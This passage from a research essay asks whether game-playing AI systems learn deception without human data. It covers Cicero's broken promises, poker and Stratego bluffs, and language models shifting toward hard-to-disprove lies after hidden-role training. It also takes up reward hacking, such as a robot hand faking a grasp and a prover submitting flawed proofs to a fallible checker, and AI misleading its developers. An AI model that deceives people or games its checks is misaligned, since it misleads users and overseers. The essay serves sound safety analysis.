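| Humans to humans | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word less often than people did, and it was about half as persuasive. But it sent about twice as many messages per player. Each Cicero player broke about 1.3 commitments per game, including those to other copies of Cicero, which is nearly as many as the 1.4 for each human.

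The software was also unreliable. In a check, only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It couldn't detect false promises of a general alliance, a kind of deception close to what Park and colleagues found. The study is therefore good evidence that Cicero didn't break promises unusually often, but weak evidence that it was more honest than people.

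The players had the opposite impression. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor judges, correctly identifying only five lies among the 2,276 messages between humans. They also lied to Cicero more readily. Of all the messages they sent, 3.7% were lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to other people.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested whether Cicero needed to talk. In each of 180 games among copies of Cicero, three copies could communicate and four couldn't. The most useful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, too little to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero's strength therefore seems to have come mainly from its tactics. These games don't show how a silent Cicero would do among people, who might refuse to work with it.

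Cicero's predictions may also help people detect lies. One check in *Should I Trust You?* (2025) compares the moves a player proposes with the moves Cicero predicts, and treats a mismatch as a possible sign of deception.

### Programs that make and break agreements

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind studied broken promises without any human language. They began with no-press programs that had learned by imitating people and then improved through reinforcement learning, and gave them a way to agree on contracts for the next turn. In one version, two players could promise not to attack each other. In another, they could agree on exactly what each of their units would do. The programs simulated how the game might continue under different contracts and looked for ones that benefited both sides.

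When contracts were binding, programs that could make the more detailed kind won up to 2.5 times as often as programs that couldn't communicate. Kramár and colleagues then let some programs, which they called deviators, break contracts they had agreed to. Even simple deviators won almost three times as often as programs that always kept their contracts.

But when most of the other programs retaliated against players who had broken agreements, simple deviators won less often than honest programs. Kramár and colleagues then optimized a deviator to play against programs that retaliated. It broke agreements very rarely but still had a slight advantage. Retaliating also put the programs that did it at a disadvantage, so further learning might have led them to stop.

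These programs couldn't use language to mislead anyone, yet they benefited from breaking agreements until other players started punishing it. The incentive came from the rules and from the other players' trust. However, the experiment doesn't show that programs would have discovered betrayal through self-play, because the researchers gave some of them the ability to break agreements.

### Language models as Diplomacy players

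In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), general language models negotiated and played the full game without special training. They broke 60–78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack, and kept more of their promises to defend or stay neutral. They were more likely to betray their immediate neighbors, who are natural allies early in the game and rivals later.

These figures can't be compared directly with Cicero's 0.76% because that figure counts broken commitments per message, and most messages contain no promise. A broken promise also isn't necessarily a lie, since a model may fail to account for an earlier promise or write its orders incorrectly.

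*SPIN-Bench* (2025) found less evidence of deception. Another language model judged that over 98% of 1,864 negotiation messages matched the sender's stated objectives. This doesn't show that players kept their promises, since a player can state an objective and then act differently. OpenAI's o1, a strong planner, ended up with fewer supply centres when it could negotiate than when it couldn't, and the models often failed to adapt after a betrayal.

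Newer models may play quite differently. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) offers a way to compare them with people. It uses a language model to label the tactics in each message, then relates those tactics to success in the game.

This shows that a language model doesn't need records of Diplomacy games to negotiate in the game and break its promises. But language models learn from human writing, including stories and arguments about betrayal, so it doesn't show what a program would do without human data.

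### What did the human data supply?

For no-press Diplomacy, human data supplied conventions. DORA could calculate well, but it couldn't predict which of several equally good arrangements a human ally would expect. Recorded games showed which arrangements people used, and piKL kept the program's play close to them.

Cicero also learned English from human data. The Cicero paper notes that in earlier experiments, programs trained by self-play developed languages that people couldn't interpret, even when the programs succeeded at their tasks. A program can't make or break a promise to a person in a language that person doesn't understand. Lying to people in words therefore seems to require human data, or at least a language that people have designed. The data also supplied some ready-made lies, such as Cicero's claim to have a girlfriend.

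Diplomacy itself gives players a reason to mislead, because it rewards those who hide an attack until it is too late to stop. DORA learned to handle secret, simultaneous orders in the two-player variant without seeing a human game, and the poker and Stratego programs also learned to bluff without human data. Human data made Cicero understandable enough for people to trust it, which also gave it more ways to mislead them.

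We don't know whether a program would learn to make false promises entirely by itself. Kramár and colleagues' programs started from human play, and the researchers chose which programs could break agreements. A cleaner experiment would be to train a program like DORA from scratch, give it a fixed set of contracts it could offer and break, and record whether it learned to offer ones it wasn't going to keep.

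## Is a learned bluff deception, and does it carry over beyond the game?

A bluff meets two published definitions of deception, but it doesn't mislead on average if the opponent knows how often the bluffer bluffs. Poker and Stratego programs can't deceive anyone outside their games, because they can only make moves. Language models can. In one experiment, training on games with secret roles changed how a model misled a simulated customer but didn't clearly change how often it told the truth.

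### What counts as deception

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They based the definition on behavior because it is hard to say whether AI systems literally have beliefs and goals. One of their examples is a hand in which Pluribus made a large bet without the best cards and the professionals folded. (They call Pluribus the first superhuman heads-up program, but that was Libratus.) Another is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which sent troops to one area as a distraction. AlphaStar's training used expert data, so it didn't learn to bluff without human input.

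Their definition also covers systems with no hidden cards or opponents. For example, people trained a simulated robot hand by approving its attempts to grasp a ball. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it had grasped the ball.

Other researchers require intent. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Ward developed with other colleagues. It relies on causal models, which represent how each player's choice affects the others. One player deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

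- **False belief.** The claim is false, but the target acts as if they had seen that it was true, and would have acted differently had they seen that it was false.
- **No shared mistake.** The deceiver doesn't believe the claim.
- **Intent.** The deceiver acts in order to cause the target's decision. If that decision were guaranteed anyway, the deceiver would be willing to act differently.

Their example is an army that is strong 90% of the time. It can defend or retreat. The enemy sees which it does, and wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army earns 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. At equilibrium, the army always defends, and the enemy attacks only if it retreats. A weak army therefore earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. If the enemy were certain not to attack, a weak army would retreat and earn 3, so it defends to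 prevent the attack. All three conditions hold, even though both sides play an equilibrium.

### One poker bluff and one Stratego bluff

In the one-bet game, suppose player 1 bets a losing card and player 2 folds. She would also have folded if she had seen that his card was a winner, but would have called if she had seen that it was a loser. By the causal definition, she falsely believes that he has a winning card. He knows that he doesn't, and he would have no reason to bet if she were going to give up the pot anyway, so the bluff is deception. Park and colleagues' definition requires a regular pattern, and betting half of all losing cards is one.

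In the Stratego example, DeepNash used a Scout to chase an enemy 8 as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent attacked it with the Spy, which made sense only against the 10, so the opponent clearly held a false belief. Intent is harder to establish, because a game record doesn't show whether the network would still have chased the 8 if the opponent's response had been fixed. Sahbane and colleagues can test for intent automatically by checking every possible situation, but they warn that this may be infeasible in larger games.

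Perolat and colleagues say they use terms like "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, to describe DeepNash's behavior as a human observer might naturally interpret it. They don't try to settle whether the behavior is deception.

Neither bluff is a lie. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2020) distinguishes lying, which depends on messages having accepted meanings, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets them. A bet puts chips in the pot, but it has no accepted meaning such as "I have a strong hand".

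Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* similarly reports that, for Pluribus, a bluff is a strategy for making opponents fold, not a lie. This is the reporter's paraphrase of an interview with Noam Brown, whom the article quotes as saying that the program is "focused on playing a strategy that's unpredictable". A person can deceive without lying, so a bluff could still be deception even if it isn't a lie.

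| Definition | Poker bluff that makes player 2 fold | DeepNash's Scout posing as the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Systematically causing false beliefs | Yes, as part of a regular strategy | Yes, if DeepNash does this regularly |
| Intentionally causing a decision based on a false belief | Yes | Probably, but nobody has tested intent |
| Lying | No | No |

People's judgments of deception seem to depend more on the listener's false beliefs than on the speaker's false statements. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared five measures of deception with human ratings of language models' conversations. A measure of how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth correlated most strongly with the ratings (0.788), compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements.

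### Can a bluff mislead someone who expects it?

A serious objection to calling an equilibrium bluff deception is that it need not mislead the opponent. In the one-bet game, if player 2 knows player 1's strategy, she correctly concludes from a bet that he has a winning card with probability two-thirds.

His play even leaves her better informed on average. Before he acts, she gives each card a probability of one-half. Afterward, the probability she gives to the card he holds is two-thirds if it is a winning card, one-third if he is bluffing and 1 if he checks. Over many hands, these average two-thirds. If he never bluffed, she would always know his card. Bluffing withholds some of that information, but it doesn't distort her beliefs overall.

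The causal definition doesn't capture this because it infers beliefs from actions. Player 2 thinks one in three of her opponent's bets is a bluff, and she chooses at random between folding and calling. Yet under the definition, she believes he has a winning card when she folds and a losing card when she calls. Taken literally, the definition even counts some bets with winning cards as deception, because if she calls one, she acts as if his card were losing, which is what he wanted.

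One reply is that player 2 can be right about player 1's bets on average and still be misled in a single hand. When player 1 bluffs, he knows he has a losing card, but her estimate of the probability that he has a winning one rises from one-half to two-thirds. If he had checked, she would have known that his card was a losing one. The bluff moves her belief away from the truth, and he may win the pot because of it. Sobel likewise concludes that deception is compatible with equilibrium.

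Another reply is that real opponents don't know the strategy. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) analyzes players who have only coarse knowledge of what others do. An earlier version, *Towards a theory of deception*, describes them as knowing how others behave on average across a group of situations, but not in each one. In this account, someone deceives such players by choosing actions that lead them to wrong conclusions and taking advantage of the mistake.

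For example, suppose that half the hands in the one-bet game are small, with an ante of 1 and a bet of 2, and half are large, with an ante of 10 and a bet of 20. Player 1 bluffs with 98% of his losing cards in large hands and none in small ones. Player 2 knows only that he bluffs with 49% of his losing cards overall, which is correct but misleads her in every large hand. Because 49% is slightly too low to justify calling, she always folds. He averages 9.8 chips in large hands and nothing in small ones, compared with 5 and 0.5 at equilibrium.

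The players who faced Ataraxos found some of its bluffs far too risky by human standards, so their experience with human opponents was a poor guide to when it would bluff.

Still, a program that plays an equilibrium strategy doesn't rely on its opponents being wrong. In the original one-bet game, player 1 averages the same amount whatever player 2 believes about his bets. But a fraud usually fails if the victim knows how it works. A learned bluff can therefore deceive a person in one hand, even though the strategy behind it would work just as well against someone who fully understood it.

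### Does consent make a difference?

Poker players agree to rules that allow bluffing, and they expect opponents to bluff. *The Moral Poker Face* treats bluffing as deception that is permissible in poker and sometimes required. It criticizes László Mérő's argument, based on game theory and Kantian ethics, that bluffing is also acceptable in everyday life. One problem is that people in everyday situations don't know that bluffing is part of the game.

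On this view, consent affects whether deception is wrong, not whether it is deception. It also matters what the players consented to. DeepNash's opponents on Gravon had agreed to play a game with hidden pieces, but they hadn't agreed to play a program. Neither had the people who played Cicero in its 2022 league games. The professionals who played Libratus and Pluribus had agreed both to a game with hidden cards and to playing a program.

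### Avalon, where some players must hide who they are

In hidden-role games, unlike in poker and Stratego, some players must conceal which side they are on. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, a program trained without human data to play one of these games, *The Resistance: Avalon*.

In the five-player version, three players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies, who know each other's identities. Only one Resistance member, Merlin, knows which side everyone is on. The players take turns proposing a team for a mission, and everyone votes on each proposal. The members of an approved team then secretly choose success or failure. Resistance members must choose success, but Spies may choose either. The mission fails if anyone chooses failure. The Spies win if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Resistance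 wins, unless a Spy correctly guesses who Merlin is.

Both sides have something to hide. A Spy who sabotages every mission will soon attract suspicion, so it can help to choose success early on, as a loyal player would. This works like a wordless bluff. Merlin has to steer the Resistance away from the Spies without seeming to know too much.

There are 60 ways to assign the roles, and DeepRole keeps a probability for each. It updates these by calculating how likely the players would have been to act as they did in each role. It also rules out assignments that contradict events: if a two-person mission fails, the two can't both be loyal. DeepRole chooses its actions using CFR, and neural networks estimate how the rest of the game will go. To train the networks, Serrino and colleagues used CFR to solve randomly generated situations, starting with the end of the game and working backward.

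DeepRole then played 2,189 games with people on the website ProAvalon. People could chat, but DeepRole neither sent nor read messages. Everyone knew which players were programs. The table shows how often a fifth player won after joining four people or four copies of DeepRole.

| Fifth player's role | DeepRole with four people | Person with four people | DeepRole with four DeepRoles | Person with four DeepRoles |
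|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 60.0% | 48.1% | 46.9% | 38.8% |
| Resistance | 51.4% | 40.3% | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| Spy | 67.4% | 59.7% | 65.6% | 57.8% |

These results are good evidence that DeepRole could hide its role from copies of itself better than people could. As a Spy among copies, it won 7.8 percentage points more often than a person did, with a standard error of about 2 points. Its lead as a Spy among people was almost as large, but that estimate comes from only 43 games and has a standard error of about 7 points.

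DeepRole's overall lead in games with people is also less certain than it looks. By chance, it was a Spy in 43 of its 80 games with four people, rather than the expected 32 or so, and Spies win more often. Adjusting for this reduces its lead from 12 points to about 10, with a standard error of about 6.

DeepRole played competitively among experienced players without having seen a human game. It concealed its role only through its votes and mission choices, so it never told a lie. Serrino and colleagues report how often it won, but not how often it misled people about its role. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) gives exact solutions for several versions of Avalon with up to six players. For these versions, as for small poker games, researchers can therefore use the rules alone to work out how much a player should conceal.

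### What language models learn from games

Pluribus can't make a false statement about its cards, because its only actions are poker moves. DeepNash, Ataraxos and DeepRole can also only make moves in their games, so no one can test whether their bluffing carries over to anything else.

Researchers can train a language model on a game and then test whether the training changes its behavior in ordinary conversation. But these models all start by learning from human text, so such experiments can't show what a program would learn about deception from games alone.

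In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides and was rewarded only for the result of each game. The models' reasoning also improved outside the games. One small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, raised its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%.

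The trained model also got better at a game called Truth and Deception, which it hadn't practiced. Its win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0%. But this is poor evidence that bluffing carried over. A version trained only on tic-tac-toe, which has no hidden information, won 79.9% of its games, close to the 81.6% for a version trained only on Kuhn poker. A standard instruction-following model with no game training won 75.5%. When the versions trained on single games played one another at Truth and Deception, the poker version did worst.

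The models also hadn't fully learned how bluffing works. In one published example, a model holds a jack, the worst card in Kuhn poker, and considers betting because its opponent calls aggressively. That reasoning is backward, because a bluff makes money only when the opponent folds.

None of the tests Liu and colleagues list measures honesty, so their results do not show whether self-play changed how truthful the models were.

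### A direct test of honesty

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, tested honesty outside the game. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on three hidden-role games: Werewolves, Undercover and Insider. The model first imitated winning turns by stronger language models, then learned by reinforcement, with a reward that depended mainly on whether its side won. In the main experiment, it controlled one player, copies of it that had stopped learning played its teammates, and a fixed language model played the other side.

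The agent's win rate on the three games rose from 33% to 81%, and it also deceived differently when it had to hide its role. The share of its speeches that stated a known falsehood fell from 13% after imitation to 8% after 180 rounds of reinforcement learning, while the share that accused a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%. Other players can often check a false statement against the record of the game, but an accusation is harder to disprove.

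This skill depended on the opponent. When the agent hid its role from the language model it had trained against, it won 74% of the time, up from 52% after imitation. Against an unfamiliar model, its win rate stayed at 37.5%.

For the honesty test, He and colleagues put the model in 290 conversations where it had a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product. Another language model played the human and judged the answers. An answer counted as a partial lie if it concealed the problem or was evasive about it.

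| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before game training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winning turns | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 rounds of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 rounds | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Outright falsehoods continued to fall with reinforcement learning, but partial lies replaced them, and the share of truthful conversations didn't change significantly from its level after imitation. Someone who counted only false statements would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest, even though it tried to mislead about as often as before.

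The shift matches what happened inside the games, which suggests that the model carried over a preference for hard-to-disprove deception. But He and colleagues didn't compare it with a model trained equally long on games without deception, so the cause could be something else about the training. The games also can't be the source of the model's dishonesty, because it was lying in most of these conversations before it had played any.

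The experiment also doesn't show how self-play affects honesty, because the honesty results come from the version that trained against a fixed opponent. He and colleagues did try training one model on both sides of the games. It improved at first, but after about 90 rounds its answers grew longer until they reached the length limit.

### Competition outside games

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition in more realistic settings by training language models to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media. Misaligned behavior emerged even when they explicitly told the models to stay truthful. This supports the idea that rewarding a model for winning can make it less honest, though these models learned to persuade an audience rather than bluff an opponent.

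There is also some evidence of transfer in the other direction. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which language models have goals and some have private information. The models were never told to deceive, but they often did. Two methods for making models more honest, both developed in other settings, reduced deception in the game. One adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, and stronger adjustments reduced deception further. This suggests that a language model's honesty in a game and its honesty elsewhere have something in common.

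## Do these results weaken the case for making AI safer by restricting its training data?

The results weaken the simplest version of the case, which is that an AI trained without data about people won't learn deceptive strategies. Programs have learned to bluff from little more than the rules of a game. But the researchers who proposed restricted training mostly wanted an AI that would be bad at manipulating people and whose work its developers could check more reliably, and a poker match is a poor test of either goal.

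### Three proposals and what they cost

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes a detailed case for advanced AI that doesn't model people. A human model here is any part of an AI that predicts what people want, approve of or do.

Kumar and Garrabrant's first reason is that an AI's work is easier to check if the AI hasn't learned what its reviewers approve of. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and the design looks good to reviewers. The design is probably good if the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about reviewers, but if it has also learned what they approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material, so that a higher score reveals less about what the student knows.

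Their other main reason is that developers make mistakes. If a programming error reverses an AI's goal, the result is probably less terrible when the goal was to solve puzzles than when it referred to what people value. They also think a malfunctioning AI might try to hide its activity or manipulate its developers, which would be "much easier" with a good psychological model of humans. They suggest that an AI trained in a procedurally generated world, which a program builds from rules, is much less likely to develop such a model than one trained on human text and video.

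A 2020 proposal called STEM AI would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, to check that the model wasn't processing information about anything else.

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a related idea from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is to restrict what an AI may think about, whatever data it trained on. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users. A behaviorist genie could understand materials and machines in any depth, but could model minds only in ways its designers had approved. The hope is that this would avoid several dangers at once, including the AI deceiving or manipulating its programmers.

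Supporters of these proposals acknowledge large drawbacks. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it isn't obvious how to use such an AI well. A superhuman theorem prover doesn't by itself give people the future they want, and specifying a useful task is hard without referring to what people care about. Avoiding human models completely may also be impossible, since even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it. STEM AI couldn't help researchers align later systems with human values, because its safety depends on not modeling people. It might therefore speed up the development of dangerous technology without making that technology safer.

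Arbital calls the restriction on the behaviorist genie "very severe". To enforce it, designers might need to detect every attempt to model a human or something that humans have affected. In a comment on the Arbital page, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction would help much. He wrote that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is already deeply wrong with it.

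### What data filtering has achieved

The closest experiments remove one subject from a language model's training text and leave the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes removing text related to biological threats. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list. This removed 8–9% of the total.

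The filtered models did no better than chance on one kind of test about the missing material, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, but the models were still resistant to relearning it after 10,000 training steps. Safeguards that developers add after the main training are much weaker. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), attackers can undo them with a few hundred steps.

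In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing power only about 30-fold. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for their use on more advanced AI.

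These results are about knowledge, and deception might not work the same way. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives a similar interpretation of the evidence: removing a whole field of science builds a durable safeguard, while removing examples of bad behavior doesn't. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, however, says that work on training data can build strong safeguards in both cases.

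*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimists some support. The researchers tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves when it is told that it is an AI. They compared four models of the same size as O'Brien and colleagues'. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). Each test question offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned one.

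| Training text | Questions the invented documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and their advantage persisted after the kind of further training that turns a language model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and picking an answer from two options is very different from carrying out a deception.

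Later training can also reduce the benefit of filtering, even when it uses only safe images. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, reports that such training raised the rate of unsafe outputs by about nine percentage points in models whose original data had no images flagged as unsafe.

None of these experiments removed information about people from the training data, which would be much harder than removing virology. Almost everything people write reveals something about how they think, so filtering out a small share of documents wouldn't be enough. A model may also learn from the little that remains. Rathi and Radford recall that the early language model GPT-2 picked up basic French from English documents that contained only occasional French phrases. An AI that knew nothing about people would probably need data made for the purpose, such as generated mathematics problems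 or simulated worlds.

### The argument in steps

The general argument for restricted training goes roughly like this:

1. To mislead people, an AI has to know how they think and how they will respond.
2. It can learn this only from data about people or from dealing with them.
3. Restricted training gives it neither.
4. So an AI with restricted training can't mislead people.

Kumar and Garrabrant say that manipulation is easier with a human model. None of the proposals says that it is impossible without one, but that stronger claim is easy to slip into. It can lead to three different conclusions about an AI that has never seen human data: that it has no deceptive strategies, that it has some but can't mislead people with them, or that it can't mislead its developers about itself, for example by hiding a goal or making bad work look good.

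### Would it have no deceptive strategies?

A model trained on restricted data could easily still have some unsafe capabilities. In the one-bet poker game, CFR started from random play and, without any data, came to bluff with about half its losing cards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter. Whether or not bluffing counts as unsafe, the poker result shows that a strategy can emerge without any data to filter.

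The first step of the argument is where this version fails, since bluffing at the equilibrium rate doesn't require knowing how the opponent thinks.

The behaviorist genie has the same gap, even though it restricts the AI's thoughts instead of its data. Its designers would approve some simple ways of modeling other agents, and one of the simplest is to assume, as Libratus did, that an opponent will pick the most damaging reply. A genie limited to that model could still work out when to bluff. To prevent this, its designers would have to forbid it from considering opponents at all or ensure that it never had any.

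### Would it be unable to mislead people?

Not in poker or Stratego, where programs with at most a trivial model of people bluffed professionals and other experienced players.

The rules of these games supplied much of the information that a program would otherwise need from a model of human behavior. They gave the program and the person the same short list of actions and fixed the consequences of each one. A program could bluff without knowing how to get a person's attention, what a person already believed or which words would sound sincere. Because one side's loss was the other's gain, an equilibrium strategy was safe whatever the person did.

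Diplomacy offers much less of this help. DORA, which trained without human data, was only an average player among people and could not have lied to them in English. So restricted data probably is a real obstacle to deception that depends on words or trust.

An AI trained on restricted data may not stay ignorant of people for long. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage about the missing biology into the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well, so the models had lost the facts but not the ability to use them. If the same is true of psychology, an AI that is ignorant of people stays that way only until someone lets it read about them or talk to them. Developers would then also have to restrict what the AI sees in use, which would make it even less useful. An AI with goals of its own would also have a reason to find out about the people who control its computers.

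### Would it be unable to mislead its developers about itself?

The poker and Stratego results provide almost no evidence about whether restricting an AI's training data would keep it from deceiving its developers. To mislead them deliberately, an AI would have to represent the fact that someone is evaluating it, expect the result to affect what happens next, and have a goal that misleading them would serve. Pluribus had no information about its developers, Brown and Sandholm, and no move that referred to them. Its bluffing against other players is therefore no evidence that it would have deceived them if it could. Nor can we conclude that restricted training works from the fact that it didn't deceive them.

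The relevant evidence comes from language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about people and AI, and it is hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds some evidence that certain dangerous properties are plausible and mixed evidence for others. One difficulty is that a model may seem to recognize that it is being tested only because it has memorized the test from its training data. The review also cites critics who compare research on scheming AI to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into the animals' behavior.

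Restricted training should help here, since an AI that has never read about AI tests can't recognize one from memory, but it could still learn about its evaluator in other ways. Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considers an AI trained to answer questions. Its developers want it to report what it knows, but it may instead learn to predict what a person would say. Hiding facts about people removes one route to this failure, because the AI has no ready-made human model to reuse. But Christiano argues that some information will leak in anyway, since anything people have made reveals something about how they think. He adds that training shows the AI which answers people consider correct, and the AI could use those answers to work out how people see the world. He also distrusts any method whose safety depends on keeping a fixed set of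 facts from an increasingly sophisticated system.

The simulated robot hand described earlier, which only seemed to grasp a ball, is better evidence on this question than any poker program. It was trained only on its judges' approval, with no information about human vision, and that was enough to produce behavior that misled them about its performance.

Kumar and Garrabrant foresaw a slower version of this. When developers reject a flawed design, fix the system and try again, they favor versions whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure on an AI that can aim at human approval directly. That seems right, because developers make far fewer such choices than a training algorithm does. But even this weaker pressure means that restricting the data can't make an AI's work fully independent of the people who check it.

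### Is mathematics different from poker?

A defender of restricted training can reply that all this evidence comes from games against an opponent, while the proposals are about mathematics, science and engineering. Bluffing helps only against an opponent who can't see what the player knows, and an AI that works alone on an equation has no such opponent. On this view, the programs learned to bluff because their developers trained them on poker, and developers can avoid the problem by not training AI on games like poker.

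This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the poker results defeat the case for STEM AI, but it changes the proposal. The absence of an opponent now makes the training safe, and that depends on the task and its rewards, not on whether the data includes people. Developers can easily remove people from the data and still train the AI against an opponent, or do the reverse.

In debate, two copies of an AI argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. Kumar and Garrabrant count it among the methods that rely on human models, but suggest that some of the technical results might carry over if an algorithm replaced the human judge. That would remove people from the training, but each copy would still have an opponent and would gain whenever it hid a weakness in its case from the judge.

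Simulated worlds raise the same issue. A single program exploring a generated landscape has no rival to deceive. But if its developers add other programs that compete with it for food and can't see its strength or how much it is carrying, a weak program can benefit from acting like a strong one, even though the world contains no human data. A Stratego player can benefit in the same way from moving a weak piece as if it were a strong one.

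Even an AI that trains alone is usually scored, and the scoring can be wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases in which simulated evolution exploited badly chosen scores and unknown software bugs. One experiment scored simulated creatures by the greatest height their center of gravity reached, so a creature could score well by being tall instead of jumping. Simulated evolution has no model of people or of anything else and keeps whatever scores well.

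An AI can learn a more troubling kind of deception when its human graders see only part of what it does. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites a proof by Lang and colleagues that training on feedback from such graders can lead to "deceptive inflating", in which an AI makes its performance look better than it is. It also cites experiments in which optimizing for human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

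### A prover and a fallible checker

A small example shows how this could happen in pure mathematics. Suppose an AI, the prover, trains only on mathematics problems and can find a correct proof for half of them. When it fails, it can either say so or submit a flawed proof. A second program, the checker, accepts every correct proof and a share e of the flawed ones. The prover earns 1 point for each accepted proof and nothing otherwise.

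Admitting failure earns 0 points, while submitting a flawed proof earns an average of e. If e is above zero, training will push the prover toward submitting a proof every time. Suppose the prover can solve 50 out of 100 problems, and 10% of its flawed proofs get through. The checker then accepts 50 correct proofs and 5 flawed ones, so one accepted proof in 11 is wrong. That share will grow, because training also reinforces the kinds of flaw that get through. If the prover learns to write flawed proofs that pass 60% of the time, the checker accepts 30 of them, and three in eight accepted proofs are wrong.

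A flawed proof of this sort works like a bluff, because the prover submits it just as it would a correct one and gains if the checker accepts it. Whether it is also deception depends on what the prover has learned. The prover may have some internal sign that the proof is flawed, or it may only have picked up habits that get rewarded. The reward and the harm to anyone who relies on the proofs are the same in both cases.

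The developers could fix the incentive by subtracting f points for each rejected proof. A flawed proof then earns e − (1 − e)f on average, so submitting one is worse than admitting failure only if f is greater than e/(1 − e).

| Flawed proofs that pass | Accepted proofs that are wrong, if the prover always submits | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | More than 0.11 points |
| 60% | 38% | More than 1.5 points |
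| 90% | 47% | More than 9 points |
| 100% | 50% | No penalty is enough |

Large penalties can discourage the prover from submitting even correct proofs. If the checker also rejected 10% of correct proofs, a penalty of 9 points would reduce the prover's expected score for a correct proof to zero, so it would gain nothing by submitting proofs.

Random audits can deter flawed proofs even when the checker misses every flaw. Suppose each accepted proof earns one point, but the developers fully verify a random share a of them and give any flawed proof they find a 9-point penalty instead. A flawed proof then earns (1 − a) − 9a points on average, which is negative if they audit more than a tenth of accepted proofs. A poker player has to tolerate some bluffing because the rules fix the price of a call, but developers can change the rules for their own prover.

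The best fix is a checker that makes no mistakes. A formal proof checker comes close because it verifies each logical step, which brings e to nearly zero for the statement it is given. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the question people wanted answered. If the prover also writes the formal statement, it can earn its point by proving something easier.

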